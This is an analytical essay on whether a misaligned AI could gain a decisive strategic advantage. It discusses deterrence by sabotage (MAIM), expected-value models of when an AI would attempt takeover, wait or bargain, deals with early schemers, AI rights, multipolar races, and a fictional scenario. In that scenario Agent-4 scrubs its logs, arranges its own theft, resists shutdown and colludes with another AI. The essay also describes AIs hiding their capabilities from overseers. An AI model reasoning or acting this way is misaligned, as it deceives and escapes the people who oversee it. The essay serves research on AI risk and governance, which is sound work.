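Bostrom starts his chapter by observing that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small improvement in their brains. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution did not bring such dominance. Bostrom compares a superintelligence among people to a man among mice, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant among mice.

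Human history gives Davis some support. One member of the reading group pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had much less power than people today, and that a change in intelligence can't account for the difference. Their descendants had writing and the discoveries of hundreds of generations. Grace wondered whether better ways of storing and passing on knowledge might matter more than general intelligence. But AI is extremely good at storing and passing on knowledge. A new model starts with much of what humanity has written down, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare Sable at work to 200,000 brains that share memories. Davis's objection is stronger against the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings power than against the idea that AI could have power.

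The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025) calls the possibility of superintelligence arriving overnight the weakest part of the book's case, but it also compares people who plan to trap a superintelligence with five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. Children don't know which clues will give them away, such as the superglue on their hands, and their parents catch them with little effort. The comparison works well for deception. But parents are also bigger than their children, own the house and control the money, whereas humans would own the buildings an AI runs in and pay for its electricity, at least to begin with.

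Powerful countries often fail to control weak ones. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, as well as North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently rejected every attempt at contact. He was arguing against the idea that AI would let the United States impose its values on China at an acceptable moral cost. He allows that an AI unable to do this might still take over civilisation or badly destabilise it.

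The United States wanted governments in Kabul and Saigon that local people would support, and weapons could not produce that support. Killing people is a different aim, and any modern navy could kill everyone on North Sentinel Island in an afternoon. A paperclip maximiser that could run its own factories would need nobody's support and would have no objection to killing. But while it still needed people to run the power stations, it would depend on their cooperation, much as an occupying army does, and people who knew what it was could refuse to work.

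### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Some prominent people wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. Walker lists the mathematician John von Neumann as a supporter of preventive war, and says the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported it at times. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international agency control of nuclear technology and removed the Security Council veto on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because the West could have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

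The idea of a preventive war persisted after the monopoly ended, since the Americans kept a large lead for some years. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, rejected it. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, he said that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might act where the Americans did not. Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and no sensible government would risk its whole territory to gain another tenth. A paperclip maximiser would stake everything on doubling its output at any odds better than even. Human leaders also have to worry that generals will refuse orders, or that their movement will split over what to do with power once it has won, whereas Bostrom expects an AI to act as a single agent. A first strike in the 1940s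 would have killed huge numbers of people, which troubled Americans but might not trouble an AI. An AI might also have technology that could disarm everyone without bloodshed, which might tempt even a scrupulous government.

The claim about internal divisions is the weakest. Sable puts off making itself fully superintelligent because it isn't sure that its successor would share its goals. An AI that worked through thousands of copies and specialised helpers would also have to keep them loyal, though this would probably be easier than it is for a general to keep soldiers loyal.

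The American nuclear monopoly also seems unlikely to have been decisive. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and it had to deliver them by bomber. A participant in Grace's reading group noted that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. He thought that losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Another participant thought the Americans could have struck early and built more bombs while the Soviets were in disarray. Neither view can be tested, but the first seems more plausible for most of the period.

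If the American nuclear monopoly was never decisive, American restraint is poor evidence of what anyone would do with a decisive advantage. It is better evidence of how production bottlenecks can limit a technological lead. The Americans knew how to build an atomic bomb four years before anyone else, but for most of that time they didn't have enough bombs to conquer a large country.

### Sabotage before the finish

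A superintelligent weapon might not have that limitation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The free world must prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". A government that believed this about a rival's project would have a strong motive to stop the project before it was finished.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this motive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the principle that no nuclear power will attack another that can still strike back. If one state came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the world, its rivals would have reason to interfere, because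 they would be at its mercy if it kept control of the AI and everybody would be in danger if it lost control. The rivals could begin with spying and quiet damage to training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on nearby power plants and finally the destruction of data centres. Each state knows that the others would do this, so none tries to build such an AI.

The theory depends on states taking the threat of domination seriously, but domination would be hard to achieve. *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, which defends deterrence, argues that a monopoly on power would probably require a way round mutual assured destruction, which it calls "a high bar". An attacker would have to kill or paralyse the leaders who could order retaliation, destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons, including those on submarines, or survive the retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman,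 2024) adds that the leap in military power would have to be very rapid, because other states could match a gradual one or intervene before it was complete. But rivals would act on what they fear, so they may sabotage a project that would never have given its owner such power.

That is one of the main objections to MAIM. *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom* argues that a regime of sabotage, blackmail and attacks on power plants sounds like a "hot war", and objects that Hendrycks and his colleagues accept it as the default while dismissing a moratorium on AI development as not viable. Katzke and Futerman worry that a state might launch a limited attack in the hope that its victim would not retaliate fully. Sabotage usually only delays a project, so the saboteur may have to repeat it. If each attack has a 10% chance of starting a war, five attacks have a

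$$1-0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

chance of starting one.

Rivals would also find it hard to know when to sabotage a project. A nuclear strike on a city is obvious, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one training a harmless model. Rivals who attack too early risk starting a war over a harmless model, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late to stop a dangerous one.

Katzke and Futerman would rather have an agreement not to build superintelligence. They think states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it believes the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the others did. If they are right, states mainly need a reliable way to check that nobody is cheating. Inspection is difficult, but a government that knew enough about foreign data centres to sabotage the right one at the right time would already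 have much of the information that inspectors need.

### An AI that its makers trust

MAIM could stop a misaligned AI even if its makers believe it is loyal. Rival governments don't share the makers' confidence, and they would fear a loyal AI just as much, so they would attack any project that seemed close to dominance. This is an advantage over schemes that rely on the makers to discover the AI's real goals.

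But the threat of sabotage deters the people who run the project, not the AI. An AI that depended on a few data centres would have its own reasons to avoid provoking an attack on them, but it could do that by hiding how capable it was, as Sable does with the Riemann hypothesis. Neither its makers nor their rivals would then see any need to act. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes capabilities that work as public threats from those that work only while they stay secret. A country can benefit from announcing that it has nuclear weapons, but a misaligned AI would gain nothing by announcing its plans, so its rivals might not learn of them until it was already carrying them out.

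The makers might also increase the danger by defending themselves. They would expect sabotage, so they would want their best AI to find spies and protect their computers. They might also agree to keep copies of it in several secret places in case of an attack. These precautions would be sensible if the AI were loyal, but they would give a disloyal AI control of its own security and make it much harder to destroy.

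Sabotage works best while the AI is still confined to a few known buildings. Katzke and Futerman note that an AI capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces would threaten both the state that built it and its enemies, so that state might eventually need its rivals' help to stop it. If the AI had been a popular product for years, as in *AI 2027*, there might be no single project left to attack. Foreign governments would have to shut down hospitals, banks and factories that depended on it, including those in their own countries.

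## Would the first misaligned system strike, wait or bargain?

A misaligned AI that people relied on could try to take over, wait for a better moment or cooperate permanently. Trying to take over is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than *c*, the value it places on cooperating, on a scale where a successful takeover is 1 and a failed one is 0. People can change *p*, and they can also change *c* by making cooperation more or less attractive to the AI.

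If a machine values every paperclip equally, people can hardly raise *c*, the value of cooperating as a fraction of the value of a successful takeover. Suppose they offered it the world's entire steel output, about 1.9 billion tonnes a year, for a thousand years. That would make about 2 × 10¹⁸ paperclips, while the whole Earth would make 6 × 10²⁷. The offer would give *c* a value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the machine would do better to attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above about one in three billion. People would have to hand over half the planet to raise *c* to one half. An AI that mainly wanted to keep one data centre running might already have a *c* of 0.98, and would attempt a takeover only if it were more than 98% sure of winning.

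Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives Omohundro described are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of winning. Such an AI is less likely to win and has less reason to fight instead of cooperating. If nobody can build reliably safe systems, Shulman suggested building ones whose demands are easy to satisfy, and making credible promises that narrow the gap between what they get by cooperating and what they could get by winning. This advice suits AIs with modest wants, but one commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expected AIs to value the peaceful alternatives at close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours.

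Even an AI with modest wants may have a low *c* if it expects its makers to get rid of it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a system sharing 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement sharing 80%. The owner therefore has good reason to delete the first system and can legally do so. An AI that expects this gains little by behaving well, and threats of punishment can't deter it because it already expects to lose everything.

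### Acting now or later

Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of taking over today and would have a 90% chance in six months. Each month, there is also a 5% risk that its makers will replace it or shut it down, or that a rival will overtake it. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9 \times 0.95^6 \approx 0.66$$

so the AI waits. If the monthly risk is 20%, waiting is worth only 0.24 and the AI does better to act now. The two choices are equal at a monthly risk of about 13%.

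The AI could also act partway through the six months. If its chance of success rises steadily over that time and the monthly risk is 10%, it does best to act after nearly five months. If the monthly risk is above about 17%, waiting even one month isn't worthwhile.

The AI would accept a permanent bargain only if it were worth more than its best chance of taking over. If its monthly risk of being replaced is 5%, it would reject an offer worth 0.5, because waiting is worth 0.66. At 20%, it would accept the same offer, because its best alternative is an immediate attempt worth 0.4. This assumes that the AI still benefits from the bargain after its makers replace it. An AI at greater risk of replacement is therefore more likely to strike early, but it would also accept a smaller offer.

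A leading AI is less secure when it has close rivals, and its owner's next model may be the closest. A tight race could therefore provoke early takeover attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this of a young AI that fears a second superintelligence. In this example, the secure AI does nothing suspicious for six months and eventually takes over about two times in three. The insecure AI tries to take over immediately and fails six times in ten, and those failures give people evidence they would not otherwise have had.

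A failed takeover could still do great damage. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a catastrophe but not to dominate the world. An AI that released a disease and then lost might kill millions.

People face a similar decision about timing, except that their position gets worse as they wait. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people who can halt AI development while they are still strong enough. They would want to halt it if they expected a worse bargain later, but they need to know how capable the AI has become. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its ability. In the model, when hiding is easy enough and highly capable AIs are not too common, all the highly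 capable AIs hide their ability, including the aligned ones, so concealment isn't evidence of misalignment and tests don't tell people when to act.

### Would it build its own successor?

An AI could improve its chances by building a more capable one, but the economist Joshua Gans thinks a paperclip maximiser might refuse to. His paper *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models a "jungle" economy, where the strong take whatever they want from the weak and the paperclip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only through one whose goal is to accumulate power.

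That helper would become stronger than the paperclip AI, seize its resources and use them to get stronger still, not to make paperclips. The paperclip AI has the same control problem with its helper that people have with the paperclip AI, so it leaves the helper switched off. It would still switch on research AIs to find better ways of making paperclips, but it would have to buy its steel like everyone else, and people would be no worse off.

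The paperclip AI could order the helper to gather power, hand it over and stop. Gans replies that the helper could never be certain it had finished, much like the machine that keeps recounting its million paperclips. So it would go on accumulating power, using resources the paperclip AI wanted for itself.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, also doubts that capable AIs would naturally try to improve themselves. Salib wrote on the Alignment Forum that a successor whose goals had changed would want to protect its new goals, so the original AI could not count on undoing a mistake.

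Gans's result depends on the successor being certain to keep everything for itself. Suppose the paperclip AI has a 5% chance of taking over by itself, while a successor would have a 90% chance. If a takeover that produces paperclips is worth 1 and *q* is the probability that the successor also wants paperclips, building it is worth 0.9*q*. This is more than 0.05 if *q* is above about 6%, so the paperclip maximiser would build even a successor that was probably disloyal. But an AI that gets 0.95 of a takeover's value from cooperating would not build even a perfectly loyal one. Gans's argument is a better reason to expect restraint from an AI that does well by cooperating than from a paperclip maximiser.

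The AI might also solve the alignment problem for itself. Gans accepts that the paperclip apocalypse becomes possible again if an AI can control its successors with perfect confidence, or can improve without creating a separate AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to doubt that an early system could do this. Its makers failed to align it, and it would have to do better than they did while working in secret with less feedback. It might not know what it would want after further thought. If these doubts are correct, runaway self-improvement could not begin until some system solved the problem, but it could then be as fast as people fear.

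The AI could also improve itself in small steps, checking after each one that it had kept its original goal. If every step carries a 1% risk of losing that goal, the goal survives a hundred steps only 37% of the time. If the risk is 0.1%, it survives 90% of the time. The AI might get better at checking as it became more intelligent. But checking takes time, and rivals could catch up with a system that improved this carefully.

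The threat from those rivals could outweigh its caution. If a paperclip maximiser expects another AI to win and make no paperclips, it does better by building a successor with a 10% chance of sharing its goal. A close race could therefore restart the runaway, but the system that ended up in control might not share the goals of the first misaligned AI or of the people who started the process.

Companies build new models whether or not the existing ones approve. An AI that objected would have to sabotage the work or refuse to help with it. Like its makers, though, it would not want the next system to have goals that nobody chose.

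### Paying an AI to confess

Redwood Research's proposal starts from that common interest. In its opening story, a schemer called CoCo-Q arrives in March 2028. A schemer is an AI that hides its misaligned goals and works against its makers. CoCo-Q is too weak to take over, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages safety research. In December its makers deploy a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over, so neither people nor CoCo-Q get what they want.

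People could instead have paid CoCo-Q to reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report any security holes it knew about. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept the deal. Redwood Research intends such offers for AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It expects that powerful AIs that always want more will ignore them.

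Even a paperclip maximiser might accept a deal if it were weak enough. Suppose it has a 1% chance of ending up in control, while people have a 50% chance of keeping control. Its help would raise their chance to 70%, and in return they promise it 5% of everything they then control. If it trusts them, the AI can expect 3.5% instead of 1%, and people can expect 66.5% instead of 50%. But if it thinks there is a 20% chance that they will keep the promise, it can expect only 0.7%, so it will refuse unless they promise more than about 7%.

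A company has no authority to promise anyone 7% of humanity's future. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats this as a separate problem from whether the AI believes the promise, and expresses more doubt than earlier work about whether large gains from trade exist. An AI might want things that people find abhorrent, or be unable to prove that it has stopped plotting. According to the post, the most promising deals are for things that people can check immediately, such as evidence of misalignment. It also warns that a fast takeoff could leave very little time for deals. Within a month, an AI might go from being controlled well enough that the company doesn't need a deal to being too powerful to accept anything the company could offer.

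### Property and contracts

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs some of the legal rights that corporations have. They begin with a game in which people and a misaligned AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The numbers are illustrative:

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
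| AI attacks | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein show that giving the AI a right not to be deleted is a fragile remedy. Suppose people may still exploit the AI, but the right moves 1,500 of their 5,000 payoff to it. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. But if exploiting the AI yields only 3,999 in total, no division works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. The AI might also doubt that people would respect the right for long.

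Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Property would give an AI something to lose, so fines could deter it. The rights would also allow many small bargains, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure, though they would not make a treaty against mutual destruction enforceable, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. In the game above, attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000. If both sides expected to earn more than that from future trade, each would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it. But an AI that expected people to attack would still do better by attacking too.

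Letting an AI hold assets would also give it resources for a takeover. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers this objection to its proposal for "A-corps", corporations that AIs would run and that would hold assets. An AI might behave well only until its corporation was rich enough for it to stop. The paper replies that a misaligned AI would want resources anyway and would otherwise get them in less visible ways, whereas a court can confiscate a corporation's assets. Confiscation would work only while courts were more powerful than the AI.

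### When one side no longer needs the other

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side. They write that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity "may simply not need anything from humans". They think comparative advantage could keep humans useful to AIs for a long time before that happens. Even if an AI were better than people at everything, its time might be so valuable that it would pay them to do the simpler work.

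Mohseni replies that being useful isn't enough, because a bargain with people must be worth more to the AI than the resources they need. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that cares nothing for them would lose 8% of its output without their cooperation, and a conflict would cost it another 5%. The total of 13% is more than 10%, so a bargain that leaves people as well off as before is possible. Once robots have replaced most workers, those losses might fall to 2% and 1%. The AI would then be better off taking the resources, whatever it had promised.

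In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson argues more hopefully that even a paperclip maximiser that nobody can punish or escape might tax people instead of robbing them. Suppose it can either seize 100 units of zinc this year and only 10 a year afterwards, because discouraged people produce less, or tax people 40 units a year indefinitely. Taxing is better if it values next year's zinc at more than two thirds of this year's. A digital mind might well be that patient. Thompson adds that designing AIs to care only about the short term could backfire, because an impatient AI would take everything at once.

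People might live tolerably well under such a ruler, but only while it needed them to produce zinc. If robots on the same land could produce 60 units a year, the AI would gain more by removing the people, however patient it was. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to keep human labour worthwhile, so Thompson and Mohseni mostly disagree about how long it would stay worthwhile.

An AI far stronger than people could break its promises without fear of punishment, and it would have little reason to trust people's promises if it thought they would shut it down at the first opportunity. Mohseni recommends binding AIs to future terms while people can still halt the development of more independent systems. Whatever enforced those terms would have to keep working against an AI that might later outwit it. Another AI could enforce them, but then people would depend on that AI's goals. The other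 option is to build the constraint into the AI itself, but people who could build an AI that kept its word after it no longer needed to would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

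## What changes if several systems arrive together?

If people can't make a powerful AI keep its promises, another AI might still keep them safe by restraining it, but only if that other AI survives long enough. In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to work out when it would survive. They assume that somebody has built at least one AI that plans strategically and seeks power, and ask how likely it is that a single such system ends up with no rivals.

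### Attack against defence

Their simplest model has two AIs. The leader tries to disable its rival for good, and the rival tries to put up a defence before the attack arrives. Each AI needs a time *T* to develop to the point where it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. The rival begins this development *L* later than the leader. After that, an attack takes a time *A* and a defence takes *D*. The leader can therefore strike at *T* + *A*, and the rival is safe from *L* + *T* + *D* onwards. The development time appears on both sides and cancels, so the leader wins whenever

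$$A < L + D$$

With a head start of 30 days, the model gives these results:

| Attack takes | Defence takes | Head start plus defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | 35 days | One winner |
| 60 days | 40 days | 70 days | One winner |
| 60 days | 20 days | 50 days | Both survive |
| 365 days | 100 days | 130 days | Both survive |

A rival that can defend itself exactly as fast as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts later.

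In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the head start is probably months long, while attacks and defences take days. The chance of a single winner is then at least 92%. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that an attack takes days, which is plausible if attacking means breaking into a rival's computers. If the leader first had to build robots and factories, the attack might take years, and a month's head start would make little difference.

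They also expect attacking to be quicker than defending, at least when neither side has invested much. Suppose the rival's software has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. If the rival repairs the one it found, the leader's attack still has a 99% chance of working. If the rival finds and repairs 99, the chance falls to 1%. Developers could therefore make a single winner less likely by repairing flaws in advance. Scarcer resources could also help. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the leader has a 51-day head start. The attack succeeds one day before the rival's defence is ready. If scarcity makes both take 50% longer, the defence is ready on day 126, before the attack would finish on day 150.

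*T* cancels out, which seems to contradict the idea that a fast takeoff favours the leader. Bostrom gave the example of a project with a six-month lead that needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It finishes three months before its rival reaches the nine-month mark. In the simple model this gap in capability makes no difference, because an attack succeeds or fails on timing alone and a finished defence stops any attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff matters again if a much stronger attacker can break through a finished defence. That seems more realistic, so their simplest model probably understates the advantage of a leader that is improving quickly.

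### When the leader isn't sure it leads

In later versions of the model, each AI chooses what to do according to its expected utility. A leader that loses nothing by failing will attack if it has any chance of success, so penalties for failure, such as cutting off trade, discourage attacks. A trailing AI usually does better to defend than to attack first, because attacking would require *A* + *L* to be less than *D* and would leave it with no defence if the leader struck in the meantime.

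Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' abilities, which gives people a way to influence the outcome without slowing anybody down. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has to consider that a rival may strike while it prepares its own attack. Having several rivals makes attacking even less attractive, because the leader has to beat every one. If it has a 90% chance against each of nine rivals and the contests are independent, its chance of beating them all is 39%.

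In human politics, uncertainty about the other side's strength often causes war, because it makes bargaining harder. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein can recommend such uncertainty because they assume the AIs will not bargain. They give two reasons, both from the political scientist James Fearon's work on war: each side has private information that it would gain by misrepresenting, and neither can trust the other to keep an agreement once breaking it becomes advantageous. If AIs could solve these problems, much of the advice drawn from the model would need rethinking.

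### Ten systems with a 10% chance each

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one. In their thought experiment, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single system wins, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be on their side. With ten systems whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is

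$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

That is much better than 10%, but the aligned systems would nearly always be outnumbered. If any are aligned, there is about a 90% chance that only one or two are. The chance that most of the ten are aligned is about one in 7,000.

Independence is also hard to believe in. AI companies train on much the same text, use similar methods and hire each other's researchers. A stolen copy of a rival's model isn't a new draw at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the industry's methods work well, in which case each system is aligned with probability 82%. Otherwise the figure is 2%. Each system taken alone still has a 10% chance, since 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1. But the probability that at least one of the ten is aligned is now

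$$0.1\left(1-0.18^{10}\right) + 0.9\left(1-0.98^{10}\right) \approx 0.26$$

If all ten shared exactly the same fate, it would be back to 10%.

Shared weaknesses also make a failure harder to notice. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, warns that agents with the same blind spots can all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, so their failure looks like agreement.

Even if one of the ten systems is aligned, it may not be able to protect anyone. Suppose first that the systems divide the world equally and keep the peace. People then get a tenth of everything on average, the same as with a single winner that has a 10% chance of being aligned, but the risk is different. A tenth of the world's resources, managed well, would be ample for eight billion people, so anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive should prefer a share to a gamble on the whole. Someone who thinks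 twice as many resources are always twice as good would have no reason to prefer either.

The systems might not keep the peace, however. If each of the nine misaligned systems has an independent 5% chance of releasing something catastrophic in a given year, there is a 37% chance that at least one will. The aligned system would have to stop every attempt, because a single success could be catastrophic. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could become civilian casualties of a long war between AIs, and their preference for several systems depends on such wars being rare. They also compare humanity to a small state that gains influence by joining an alliance. But a small state usually has something its allies want, such as a port or a vote, and people may eventually have nothing comparable to offer.

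### What happens with a month's lead

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario about a race this close. An American company, OpenBrain, leads two domestic rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by one month. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind and catches up by stealing one of OpenBrain's models.

In one scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-4 becomes the first AI to surpass human AI researchers in September 2027. It is misaligned and expects its makers to find out, so it quietly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned. It studies the copy and decides to cooperate with it. The scenario compares their alliance to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of instances of both AIs working throughout DeepCent. Meanwhile, NeuroMorph joins Elaris, and the combined company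 settles on an aligned model called Elara-3.

The American government then has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has removed the worst evidence from its logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway, but copies of it are already running elsewhere. Agent-4 publishes its own weights and offers its help to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen begin using it, and many put it in charge of targeting weapons.

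Agent-4 and Deep-2, as Deep-1 is now called, put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. They try to provoke a war between the human powers. When an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre fails to start one, they offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave the Earth alone, and in return Deep-2 will get half of outer space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and this division of space, which they keep secret from every government except the American one. People survive and settle the galaxies, but they permanently lose three quarters of space.

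The deal makes sense for both misaligned AIs because together they get 75% of space instead of a 10% chance of everything. Even a paperclip maximiser would accept that if it trusted the enforcement. Leaving the Earth alone would make almost no difference to it, since the Earth is such a small part of what it could reach. The human side would probably win a war, but it accepts less than its strength would justify because Elara-3 dislikes risk, as people do, and a war would kill a great many people.

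The ending depends heavily on Elara-3 being aligned. If it weren't, the three AIs could have made the same deal without reserving anything for people. The scenario's author admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and also assumes that the American government reacts more competently than it does in *AI 2027*. The treaty also needs reliable inspections. For the first few months, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and hope that less than 5% is hidden. According to the author, the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, but success was easier to model. Kokotajlo, who helped shape the story, finds it "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". The scenario is therefore a useful account of how rival AIs could come to terms, but weak evidence that they would.

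### What counts as one system?

Agent-4 and Deep-1 begin as two systems but come to act as one. Agent-4 also exists as separate copies in many countries, and different governments give those copies orders. How to count the systems therefore depends on what the count is for.

A thousand copies of one model count as a single draw when estimating the chance that any system is aligned, because they all came from the same training. Whether they would fight each other depends on what they want. If each copy wants as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, they have no reason to fight. If each wants paperclips from its own factory, their interests conflict even though their code is identical. Copies can also diverge because they have different memories and instructions, or because their owners train them further. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that copies can be dangerous together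 even when they coordinate imperfectly.

A group of AI systems might also have abilities that none of its members has. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that people should stop picturing advanced AI as a single mind with a goal. He described how a collection of AI services could together provide general intelligence, including the service of developing new AI, and called this Comprehensive AI Services. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). People could still build agents, but as products for particular jobs. On this view, a paperclip company would use one service to design machines and another to forecast demand, without any part of the system having the goal of maximising paperclips.

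In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, each of which falls short of general intelligence. For example, one agent might write a financial report by asking a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trend, even though none of them could do the whole job alone. They expect such networks to grow because specialised agents are cheaper than the best general model for most tasks.

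They supported this partly by observing that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. Public models can now complete far longer tasks, so a single model needs less help. The argument about cost doesn't depend on that limit, because a company has little reason to use its most expensive model to sort invoices, however capable that model is.

It would not be obvious when a patchwork of agents had become a superintelligence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. The change could also be sudden, if somebody introduced a much better program for assigning tasks to existing agents. The first superintelligence might then be a network of familiar products.

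Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than one powerful mind, because people can regulate what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside a model. They propose a controlled market where agents have fixed identities, post deposits that they lose if they misbehave, and stop when trading becomes abnormally fast. This would work best if the market were cut off from the outside world, but then it would be of little use. They concede that every useful connection is also a possible way out, and that agents could overwhelm the people who check their work. Someone would also have a strong incentive to give one agent an open-ended order to make money using all the others, and the whole network would then serve a single goal.

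### Rivals that cooperate against people

Several misaligned AIs could cooperate purely out of self-interest. Suppose each of ten AIs has a 2% chance of taking over alone, but together they have a 60% chance and would share the world equally. Each can expect 6% of the world from the joint attempt, three times as much as from acting alone. But if an AI thinks it has less than a one-in-three chance of getting its share after a victory, it can expect more from acting alone.

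AIs might find it easier than people do to establish that kind of trust. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 and Deep-1 at first rely on the fact that neither can take over alone. That wouldn't work between enemies whose relative strength was changing every month, so they later build Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement. This solves Fearon's second problem if all of them can check Consensus-1's goals. The three AIs are fairly sure but not certain that they got those goals right. Building a reliable enforcer is also an alignment problem, and AIs that couldn't solve it would face the same mistrust as people do.

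A single aligned AI could be very useful even if it was too weak to win a fight, because it could warn people about the plot. If the conspirators need all ten systems and each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be an informer. People would still have to believe the informer. Elara-3 told the truth about Agent-4, and the experts couldn't tell which to trust.

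AIs can also collude without any plot. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents in simulated markets divided products between them or competed less, although nobody had told them to. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, and customers would have paid more as a result. A safety test of one agent at a time would miss this. These small experiments about prices show only that agents that behave well individually can behave badly as a group, not that they would band together to take control of anything.

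### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose power to many AIs that never attack or conspire. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story about software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that companies replace their managers with it, and any that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, while selling people wonderful goods at very low prices. By the time people realise that the companies don't aim to keep humans alive, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

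Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. Both versions end the same way, because competition rewards whoever automates next. In a faster version, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and avoid a war by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Each behaves much like a paperclip maximiser, and having two rivals doesn't make it safer for people.

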